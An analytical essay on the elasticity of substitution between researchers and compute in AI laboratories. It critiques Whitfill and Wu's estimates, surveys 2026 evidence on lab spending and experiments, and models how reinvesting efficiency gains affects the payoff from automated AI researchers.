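When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory's ratio of chips to researchers will rise a lot if it can easily replace people with compute and barely change if it can't. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company first decides how much research to do and how much compute to use for training and for customers. It then chooses the cheapest combination of research compute (K_res) and staff (H) that produces that much research.

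Let w be the pay of one employee and r the price of a unit of compute. At the cheapest combination, an extra dollar spent on compute adds as much research as an extra dollar spent on staff. With a constant σ, this gives the raw-compute version of the regression:

ln(K_res/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

In the experiments version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, so the relevant price is that of one such experiment. This price is proportional to r × K_tra, where K_tra is training compute, so it rises as frontier runs grow. The same reasoning then gives

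ln(K_res/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_tra + constant

Both regressions include a separate constant for each company, which controls for differences between companies that don't change over time. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind.

| Variable | Source |
|---|---|
| Staff (H) | PitchBook headcounts, which don't separate researchers from other employees |
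| Training compute (K_tra) | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by company and year; the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Research compute (K_res) | One third of K_tra, from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
| Pay (w) | Financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports |
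| Price of compute (r) | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for their speed |

### The two results

Standard errors are in brackets:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
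| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

If σ is 2.58, a fixed stock of chips would not cap research output. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase output.

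Whitfill and Wu excluded data from 2024 because AI systems may already have been doing some of the research by then. They used local wages to avoid mistaking a change in productivity for a response to prices. If researchers become more productive with compute, companies may both pay them more and use more compute. Wages for skilled workers in the surrounding area affect what a company has to pay but probably not how it does research.

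They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the experiments version. But the raw-compute estimate since 2020 is less than one standard error above 1, and the last one is below 1. The standard errors are also less reliable than they look, because they are clustered by company and there are only four companies.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. But the amount of compute used in frontier runs grew faster than its price fell, so a frontier-size experiment became more expensive.

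Suppose a laboratory starts with 100 researchers, 100 units of research compute and a frontier run of 300 units. Some years later, pay per researcher is the same and chips cost a tenth as much. The laboratory now has 500 researchers, 10,000 units of research compute and a frontier run of 30,000 units. Its spending on research compute has doubled relative to its spending on researchers' pay.

In the raw-compute version, the laboratory spent a larger share of its budget on compute as compute became cheaper, which is how a buyer treats a substitute. The share spent on experiments also rose in the experiments version, but there a full-size experiment became ten times as expensive, so the laboratory was acting like a buyer who can't replace what it is buying.

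The answer therefore depends on b, the percentage by which a useful test has to grow when the frontier run grows by 1%. Leaving better algorithms aside, the example gives:

| b | Price of a useful test relative to pay | Useful tests per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tenth of what it was | 20 times as many | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | Unchanged | Twice as many | Can't be inferred |
| 1 | Ten times as high | A fifth as many | 0.7 |

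If b is 1, the hundredfold increase in research compute does not relieve the experiment bottleneck, because the laboratory still has only a third of the compute that a full-size experiment needs.

If laboratories had kept their frontier runs at a constant size, ln K_tra would be part of the constant and the two regressions would be identical. The estimates differ, at 2.58 and −0.10, because laboratories put cheaper compute and a great deal of new money into larger runs. Which estimate is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with those runs, and Whitfill and Wu assume a different answer in each version.

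### Research compute as a fixed share of training compute

Research compute is the weakest variable, and Whitfill and Wu call it their coarsest. The exact ratio of one third doesn't affect σ. If research compute were always nine times training compute, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, only the constant would change. But a ratio that changed over time would affect the estimate of σ a great deal.

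With a fixed ratio, ln K_tra is on both sides of the experiments regression. Its coefficient on the right can take any value, so its presence on the left doesn't affect the estimate of σ, and headcount is the only part of the left side that does. The estimate of −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was 0.1% higher when w/r was 1% higher. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but this isn't a sign of accuracy, because the same variable is on both sides.

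Suppose chip prices halve while pay and the size of the frontier run stay the same. A laboratory keeps its 100 researchers and doubles its research compute. It spends the same on each input as before, so its true σ is 1. But the data set ties research compute to training compute, which hasn't changed, so the doubling doesn't appear in the data and the estimate is zero. The estimate would be 1 only if the laboratory had halved its staff. These companies were hiring quickly, so the estimate could easily be near zero or negative even if the true σ was much higher.

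The size of the error depends on how the true ratio of research to training compute moved with prices. If the ratio rose by 0.5% for each 1% rise in w/r, with training compute held constant, the corrected estimate would be 0.4. If it rose by 1.1%, the corrected estimate would be 1, and if it fell, the corrected estimate would be below −0.10. The assumption therefore removes the evidence that would normally reveal substitution, though it doesn't force the estimate to zero.

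Whitfill and Wu could also have checked their model by reporting the coefficient on ln K_tra, which their tables don't give. In their model, it should equal 1 − σ, or about 1.1. With research compute fixed at a third of training compute, that value would require headcount to fall slightly as training compute grew, which seems unlikely for companies that were expanding both.

The fixed ratio may distort the raw-compute estimate in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Laboratories enlarged their training runs largely because bigger models worked better, but in the regression this growth appears as research compute bought because chips were cheap. If research compute grew more slowly than training compute, the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

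### The correction for better algorithms

The original raw-compute regression also leaves out algorithmic efficiency (A). In an online discussion, Whitfill acknowledged that the estimate of 2.58 is wrong if better methods let researchers run more experiments with the same compute, because the cost of an experiment then fell faster than the price of chips. He assumed that A doubled every eight months, adjusted the price of compute accordingly and got a σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The experiments version is unaffected in principle, since A cancels out.

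An estimate of 0.89 is too close to 1 to show whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements. The correction also appears to be incomplete. If A multiplies research compute, the cheapest combination satisfies

ln(A × K_res/H) = σ ln(w × A/r) + constant

In Whitfill's equation, the price on the right includes A but the quantity on the left is only physical compute, so the equation relates the price of effective compute to the quantity of physical compute.

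The omission matters because, when σ is below 1, better algorithms reduce the physical compute a lab wants per researcher. Compute per researcher would then have grown more slowly than w/r, but in Whitfill and Wu's data it grew much faster, which is inconsistent with a σ below 1 in this model. As a rough calculation, if every series grew at a steady rate, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that w/r rose about 1.7-fold a year, and including A on both sides gives a σ of about 1.5. The full correction would lower the raw-compute estimate considerably but leave compute and labor as substitutes, and it wouldn't fix the problems in the data on research compute.

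### Missing spending and unusual prices

Another objection in the discussion was that the data greatly understate what companies spend. The study's method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill agreed that the discrepancy should make people less certain of the estimates, but replied that it leaves σ unchanged as long as the proportion of spending missing from the data doesn't vary with w/r. That is correct, but the proportion may have varied with w/r, because chips became cheaper over the same years in which unreleased models and experiments may have become a larger part of the total.

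The method also requires companies to pay close to the measured prices and to adjust quickly when those prices change. AI companies get some of their compute through partnerships with investors, such as Amazon's $4 billion deal with Anthropic, and may receive bulk discounts. Much of their employees' pay is in shares that have risen enormously in value, while Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total pay. A fast-growing company may also be unable to train and manage new staff as quickly as it would like. It would then buy extra compute because it couldn't hire fast enough, but in the regression the purchase would look like a response to prices.

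### Which version the researchers prefer

When they first published their results online, the two researchers wrote that they would choose the experiments version if they had to. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed drastically. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, but said this reasoning was far from airtight, since adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong. The fixed ratio is a good reason to take that caveat seriously, because adding ln K_tra removes all the variation in measured research compute.

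The paper is more neutral, repeating the argument but adding that the raw-compute version has better data. By September 2026 both researchers had joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. In between, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress in a forecasting model. They considered this plausible but chose it mainly to simplify the model, so it isn't additional evidence for a low σ.

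### Evidence from 2026

No newer estimate of σ for AI laboratories seems to have appeared by late 2026. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments strongly complement labor. Two 2026 studies compare people and AI systems in settings where experiments are costly.

*TasteVal* gave human experts and AI models the same eight research problems and up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for each. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so the comparison tested how well they chose and interpreted experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better judgment can therefore replace some compute, at least on small problems with quick feedback. But the result doesn't measure σ, which concerns what happens when the amounts of labor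 and compute change, because every participant had the same compute budget. The experiments also didn't have to inform a larger training run, so the result can't show whether b is closer to 0 or 1.

METR (2026) compared labor, AI use and experiments by pricing all three in dollars. It studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model in the shortest possible time. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400, to cut the time by 1%. METR let AI agents spend more than $10,000 per run and estimated that people would become the better investment at a budget between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, while two older ones found only noise.

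Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs. This share mostly reflects the set-up, because the agents had constant access to four H100 servers and METR thinks they ran experiments inefficiently. In a company that minimizes its costs, the share would indicate how much research output depends on compute.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Whitfill and Wu planned to follow their study with randomized trials. Cunningham and colleagues describe an ideal trial, in which a laboratory gives its teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute and compares their progress. Random assignment would solve the problem of pay, hiring and compute all growing together. The laboratory would also know how much research compute each team used, so researchers would not have to infer it from released models.

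Such a trial is expensive, so they suggest using AI labor instead of human labor. A laboratory could run the same agent many times with different limits on thinking and on chip-hours. It can't do this with a person, who would remember the last attempt. The result would apply to that agent, however, and METR's runs suggest that agents run out of good ideas sooner than people do. A low return to extra AI labor might therefore come from the agent's limitations rather than a shortage of compute.

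To resolve the conflict between the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10, the laboratory would also have to vary the size of the run in which the teams' methods must work. Neither design would resolve it if the teams only had to improve a small model. If teams whose methods had to work in larger runs needed proportionally more compute to make the same progress, b would be close to 1.

The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Suppose doubling both would double progress, and let p and q be the multiples for doubling only researchers and only compute. The production function then implies

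p^ρ + q^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

ρ = 0 always satisfies the equation, but it is the answer only if p × q is exactly 2. For a manager who expects twice the compute to give 1.4 times the progress, σ is about 0.4 if they expect twice the researchers to give 1.2 times the progress, 0.9 if they expect 1.4 times, and 1.7 if they expect 1.5 times. Small differences in managers' guesses could therefore change the estimate from complements to substitutes.

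Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, is the closest thing to this survey so far. The interviewees expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought that abundant AI labor could learn much more from the same compute by designing better experiments, running smaller tests and doing work that needs no large experiments. Their estimates of the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's. If those figures were ceilings set by fixed compute, and labor and compute had equal weights, they would correspond to an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0.5 and 0.8. A survey could get more useful answers by asking each question twice, once for a next model of the same size and once for a model ten times larger.

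## What laboratories have done with their compute as methods improved

Whitfill and Wu had only OpenAI's ratio of research compute to training compute. Newer figures also cover MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Researchers have also published detailed records of the runs behind two open models.

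### Spending on final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to final training runs. The rest is research compute:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
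| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai but had only about a third more research compute for each dollar spent on final runs. Companies with more compute seem to expand final runs and research in roughly the same proportion. Better methods also give laboratories more effective compute. If laboratories divide that gain in the same way, they stay about as short of near-frontier experiments as before. But the estimates are uncertain, and three companies are too few to establish a rule.

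The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. They divided the number of operations needed to train each released model by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their top speed in most training and less in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that teaches models to reason. Because companies pay to develop a model before releasing it, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

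The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and their middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the company's total for final runs. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share at MiniMax falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments that led to them.

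Research compute also includes synthetic data and unreleased models, so these ratios overstate the amount of experimentation. They also compare dollars rather than operations, and chips stand idle more often during research because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. If a dollar of research compute yields half as many operations as a dollar of final training, OpenAI's ratio drops from 9.4 to 4.7.

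According to Epoch AI, R&D compute accounted for 45% of MiniMax's total costs in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff, while Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff. Excluding the estimated cost of final training runs, compute makes up about 70% of each company's combined spending on research compute and staff. The share would be higher if the staff figures included only researchers.

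With s at 0.7, the Hicks–Marshall rule becomes ε = 0.3σ + 0.7η. If σ is 0.5, ε exceeds 1 when η exceeds about 1.2. So whether better methods raise these companies' use of research compute depends mostly on how much more research they want when it gets cheaper, and much less on how easily compute replaces people. This assumes that useful experiments don't have to grow with the frontier run.

Press reports used by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so customer use made up 40% of the combined amount. According to Downing's report on the company's filing, that share was less than a third in the first half of 2026. Research and training therefore seem to have taken a growing share of Anthropic's compute even as its business grew.

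### More development for each final run

The best evidence of change over time comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that develops the OLMo family of open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 took 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 82.2% went to development, meaning searches for good settings, trials of data mixtures, ablations and failed runs. Development had taken about half of the compute for the institute's earlier models. It therefore rose from about the same amount of compute as the final runs to 4.6 times as much.

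Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages. The earlier project consisted mainly of pretraining, so it needed one major round of experiments. OLMo 3 has at least six stages, and each has its own data and settings to test:

| Stage of OLMo 3 | Share of compute used for development |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 68.5% |
| Mid-training (further training on selected data) | 97.5% |
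| Preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% |

For pretraining alone, the institute used 2.2 times as much compute for development as for the final runs. That is still about twice the earlier ratio, which is evidence that larger final runs don't always absorb all the savings. But most of the additional research compute went to questions that hadn't existed before. If each new stage of training needs its own experiments, a laboratory can run many more experiments and still not have enough.

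These figures also exclude 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the institute used to generate synthetic data. OLMo 3's largest model has 32 billion parameters, so its experiments are small compared with those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* uses logs from the development of Moshi, the speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, to show how much the ratio of total development compute to final training compute depends on what a laboratory is trying to do. The ratio was about 6.5 for Moshi's fairly standard language model and about 40 for the main speech model, which had a new design. Overall, final runs took less than 4% of the compute, design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%.

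Of the 3,534 training runs in the logs, 13% used nearly 89% of the compute. The average run in that group used about 54 times as much compute as the average run outside it. Kyutai could have doubled the number of small runs with about 11% more compute. Its researchers evidently thought the large runs were worth the compute, but the logs aren't enough to tell whether smaller runs would have led to the same conclusions.

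### Growth in efficiency, training runs and chips

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast the main quantities have grown:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period or date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining | 3-fold | 2024 estimate |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all of model development | 3.5-fold or 10-fold | 2025 and 2026 estimates |
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold | Since 2010, with few data after 2024 |
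| Total supply of AI chips | 3.3-fold | 2026 estimate |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2- to 3-fold | 2023–2025 |

The estimates of efficiency differ partly because researchers measure different things. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. That rate is lower than the other estimates, but the runs used at most 10^19 operations.

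Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. If frontier runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the chip supply grows 3.3-fold, and research keeps a constant share of the world's chips, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by about 27% a year. To offset this decline, researchers would have to increase the gain from extrapolation by about 36% a year.

The result is very different if useful tests grow more slowly than frontier runs. With efficiency rising threefold a year, the effective compute of frontier runs grows 3 × 4.5 = 13.5-fold and the effective compute available for research grows 3 × 3.3 = 9.9-fold. The outcome depends on b, which measures how fast useful tests have to grow relative to frontier runs:

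| b | Change in the number of useful tests per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9-fold increase |
| 0.5 | 2.7-fold increase |
| 0.88 | No change |
| 1 | 27% fall |

Experiments have become scarcer only if useful experiments must grow almost as fast as frontier training runs. The threshold is about 0.92 if efficiency rises tenfold a year, so it hardly depends on which efficiency estimate is right.

The conclusion does depend on how fast training runs have grown, which is where the evidence is weakest. The trend of four- to fivefold growth a year goes back to 2010, while the estimate for chips is recent. If frontier runs have grown less than 3.3-fold a year since 2024, near-frontier experiments have become more plentiful, even if b is 1. The leading laboratories may also have increased their share of the world's chips.

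Laboratories' compute has grown at least as fast as their staff. If a laboratory's stock of chips grew as fast as the world supply and its staff grew two- to threefold a year, its physical compute per employee grew by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 each year, not counting efficiency gains.

### Rising energy use and its causes

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2026), Morand, Névéol and Ligozat ask whether more efficient chips and methods have reduced the environmental impact of training. They estimated chip-hours for 234 of the 897 entries in Epoch AI's database of notable AI models; the rest lacked enough information. Energy use, carbon emissions and the use of scarce metals all rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. They conclude that laboratories have mostly used efficiency gains for larger training runs, which they describe as consistent with a rebound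 effect.

The rise is well supported, but Morand and colleagues don't separate rebound from growth that would have happened anyway. Part of their evidence is that models trained on more energy-efficient chips took more energy to train. But more recent models have both newer chips and larger budgets, so chip efficiency and training energy would be correlated even if better chips had no influence on the size of the runs. To measure a rebound, they would have to estimate how large the runs would have been with the old chips and methods, which they don't attempt. Emissions still rise when they simulate a 25% annual cut in the carbon intensity of electricity from 2019 onwards, but the simulation doesn't change the demand for computation.

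Their measure of software efficiency is also a poor indicator of whether methods have improved. They used training compute per parameter, which they expected to fall with better methods. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this measure is about six times the number of training tokens. A laboratory that gets a better result by training a smaller model on more data therefore looks less efficient, although this change was one of the largest gains Gundlach and colleagues counted. The study also leaves out development runs, so it provides no evidence about experiments.

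Expected profits could also explain why training runs have grown as methods became more efficient, without any rebound. A company that expects AI to become more valuable buys more chips, which allow larger runs, and hires more researchers, who then find better methods. Run size and efficiency would rise together even if neither affected the other.

The growth rates above fit very different values of θ, the absorption share. Efficiency rose about threefold a year and the physical compute for training runs about 4.5-fold. What matters is how fast the runs would have grown without better methods:

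| Growth in physical training compute without better methods | θ |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| 4.5-fold a year | 1 |
| 13.5-fold a year, to reach the same capability | 0 |

Laboratories could hardly have paid for 13.5-fold growth every year, so θ was probably above 0. The record doesn't show whether θ was above or below 1.

### What laboratories with few chips did

Studying Chinese laboratories partly avoids this problem. US export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, regardless of how good their methods are. These laboratories can't easily respond to a better method by buying more chips, so their choices show how they divide the compute it saves.

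Laboratories have not used their compute savings mainly to ease the shortage of experiments. DeepSeek used much of its efficiency gain to build a more capable model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also developed methods that suit a laboratory with few chips, such as a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question, so the laboratory doesn't have to train a second model to judge them.

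The spending figures show that MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their R&D compute for research rather than final training runs, but the share spent on final runs isn't clearly different from OpenAI's. If scarcity had led the two companies to limit their final runs and do more experiments, that share would have been smaller than OpenAI's, but the estimates for both are higher.

The shares may also be higher because laboratories behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these could amount to 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. A laboratory that copies abilities this way can use the research compute it saves for final runs. MiniMax's share of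 22.6% fits this explanation, but only with Hailuo included, and Z.ai's share doesn't clearly fit. If the accusation is true, Moonshot may have saved compute this way, but there are no comparable figures for how it used any savings.

Although the Chinese companies copy from others, they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. It thinks distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in resources but probably not close it. Leading laboratories can also adopt the methods that DeepSeek and others publish. So far the Chinese companies have stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier, which suggests that they have needed their efficiency gains just to avoid falling further behind.

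The comparison is useful but imperfect. Chinese laboratories can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, so the limit on their compute isn't fixed. They also have smaller revenues and pay lower salaries, and some may prefer to compete on price.

### OpenAI's faster gains in pretraining

Pretraining losses that OpenAI released in November 2026 give some idea of where its recent gains went. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports them for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before later training stages such as reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for METR, analyzes the results of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026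 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The loss of OpenAI's models kept falling, so the company evidently put much of its gains into more capable models instead of using them only to train equally good models with less compute. The loss curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who believes that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

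An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research all at once, along with computing capacity it hadn't been able to use for larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default against which other explanations should be judged.

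If gw is right, OpenAI came close to testing the fixed-frontier proposal by accident. Its largest pretraining runs stayed about the same size while researchers accumulated methods that later worked in larger runs. If its research compute grew as fast as the world's supply of chips, the number of near-frontier pretraining experiments it could run rose about elevenfold in those two years. Yet the loss fell slowly during that time. Either the additional experiments brought little progress at a fixed size, or OpenAI used the compute for something else, such as reinforcement learning.

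The second possibility is hard to check because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki. It also falls over time, but neither curve shows gains that a laboratory uses in later stages of training.

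### Compute for AI researchers

The newest use of research compute is running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, over the same six months, the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold and its AI agents' token use grew about 22-fold. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the token figure appears to include agents in departments such as sales and finance. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

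The effect on experiments depends on coding inference's starting share of research compute, which is unknown. A rise from 0.05% to 5% would have taken very little from experiments, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would have halved the share left for everything else. Total research compute was probably growing too. If OpenAI's grew at the same rate as the world's chip supply, it increased about 1.8-fold in those six months, which would have left experiments with about 1.7 times as much compute as before in the first case and about 9% less in the second. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on this kind of inference and assume that it is still small compared with spending on experiments and staff.

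Running AI systems also became more efficient over this period. In a separate post about GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it got more output from the same hardware through better caching and faster low-level code, and that the model made several of the improvements by itself. The company still describes "a compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity." This looks like a Jevons effect, since each token took less compute while internal use took far more in total. But the models also became much better at research, which would have led OpenAI's staff to use them more even if each token had still taken as much compute as before.

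AI can also increase the demand for experiments by making researchers more productive. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, since they have more ideas to test. In his formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labor and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46, but if the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2. Tadepalli starts from METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. After allowing for such an increase in compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

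Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that additional labor has already sped up research at Anthropic about twofold without running into a compute bottleneck, which he thinks rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. But Anthropic was adding chips in the same period, so the lack of a bottleneck is much weaker evidence against that view. Davidson thinks compute could still become a constraint later, which he has always considered the most plausible form of the bottleneck view.

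## How reinvestment changes the payoff from automated researchers

Suppose AI systems give a laboratory a hundred times as much cognitive labor as it has today, while its stock of chips stays the same. How much its research speeds up depends partly on how it uses the compute that better methods save. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much this choice could matter.

### A model with a hundred times the labor

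Let the pace of algorithmic progress be F(E, L), where E is the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory can run and L is its cognitive labor. Both are 1 today. F is the usual production function, with equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, so experiments and labor are complements. With these values it simplifies to

F = 2/(1/E + 1/L)

More labor finds better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency to a:

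a = L^κ

Here κ is the percentage by which efficiency rises when labor rises by 1%. The laboratory then divides the gain between a more capable frontier model and more experiments:

E = K × a^(1−θ)

K is the physical compute for experiments, which stays at 1, and θ is the absorption share.

If κ is 0.5, a hundred times the labor makes methods ten times as efficient. A laboratory that keeps its frontier model at the same capability can run ten times as many near-frontier experiments, and its pace is 2/(1/10 + 1/100), or 18.2 times today's. The other cases work the same way:

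| Frontier run after the gain | θ | Near-frontier experiments (today = 1) | Pace of algorithmic progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability | 0 | 10 | 18.2 |
| 3.2 times the effective compute | 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Same physical compute | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3.2 times the physical compute | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

All four laboratories have the same researchers, methods and compute for experiments. The last laboratory has to take chips from another use, such as serving customers, to enlarge its frontier run. Its algorithms then improve more slowly than they do today, despite the hundredfold increase in labor.

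### When the ceiling disappears

In this model, the pace cannot exceed 2E, however much labor the laboratory has. If θ is 1, E stays at 1 and the ceiling is twice today's pace. With a hundred times today's labor, the laboratory reaches 99% of that ceiling, so further AI researchers add almost nothing to the pace.

If θ is below 1, the number of experiments grows with labor, which raises the ceiling. With abundant labor, the pace is close to 2 × L^(κ(1−θ)), which has no upper limit. But this may matter little in practice. With θ at 0.9, a million times the labor gives only four times today's pace.

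If θ is above 1, adding labor eventually lowers the pace of research. With θ at 1.5, the pace peaks at about 1.2 times today's when labor has tripled, then declines, falling below today's once labor has grown about 14-fold. A laboratory that noticed this would presumably stop enlarging its frontier run or stop adding AI researchers, so this case describes a risk rather than a likely outcome.

### The effective elasticity

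The elasticity σ describes how easily labor replaces experiments. The effective elasticity, σ_eff, describes how easily labor replaces physical compute, which matters more to a laboratory short of chips. It also accounts for how much more efficient labor makes the experiments.

Let m = κ(1−θ), the percentage by which experiments increase when labor rises by 1% and physical compute stays the same. Let q be the ratio of labor's weight in output to experiments' weight, meaning the effect of 1% more labor divided by the effect of 1% more experiments. Now suppose the laboratory adds 1% more labor and gives up just enough compute to keep its pace unchanged:

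1. The labor is worth q directly and m through better methods, so the laboratory can give up (m + q)% of its compute. Its ratio of compute to labor falls by (1 + m + q)%.
2. Experiments fall by (m + q)% because of the lost compute and rise by m% because of better methods, so on balance they fall by q%. The ratio of labor to experiments therefore rises by (1 + q)%.
3. Labor is now less scarce relative to experiments, so q falls by ((1−σ)/σ)(1 + q)%. The sum m + q falls by only the fraction q/(m + q) of that, because m is constant.
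4. The amount of compute that one more unit of labor can replace is (K/L)(m + q). It falls by the percentages in steps 1 and 3 combined.

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor divided by the percentage change in this rate of exchange. Turned upside down, it is

1/σ_eff = 1 + ((1−σ)/σ) × [q/(m + q)] × [(1 + q)/(1 + m + q)]

Today E and L are equal, so q is 1, and with σ at 0.5 the formula gives:

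| θ | m | σ_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.40 |

All four values are below 1, which would imply a ceiling if σ_eff were constant. When θ is below 1, however, q shrinks towards zero as labor becomes abundant, so σ_eff approaches 1 and the ceiling disappears. With a hundred times the labor, σ_eff is about 0.9 when θ is 0 or 0.5, but still 0.5 when θ is 1. A study of laboratories in the early stages of automation could therefore measure an elasticity well below 1 even if compute imposed no hard limit later.

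Davidson makes a similar argument in his note for Forethought, drawing on studies of the wider economy. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital tend to be higher over longer periods, and he cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms need time to invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers might likewise gain little from them until it reorganizes its research around abundant labor. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could complete that reorganization in days or weeks. In the small model, however, reorganizing helps only if the laboratory doesn't put the entire gain into its frontier run.

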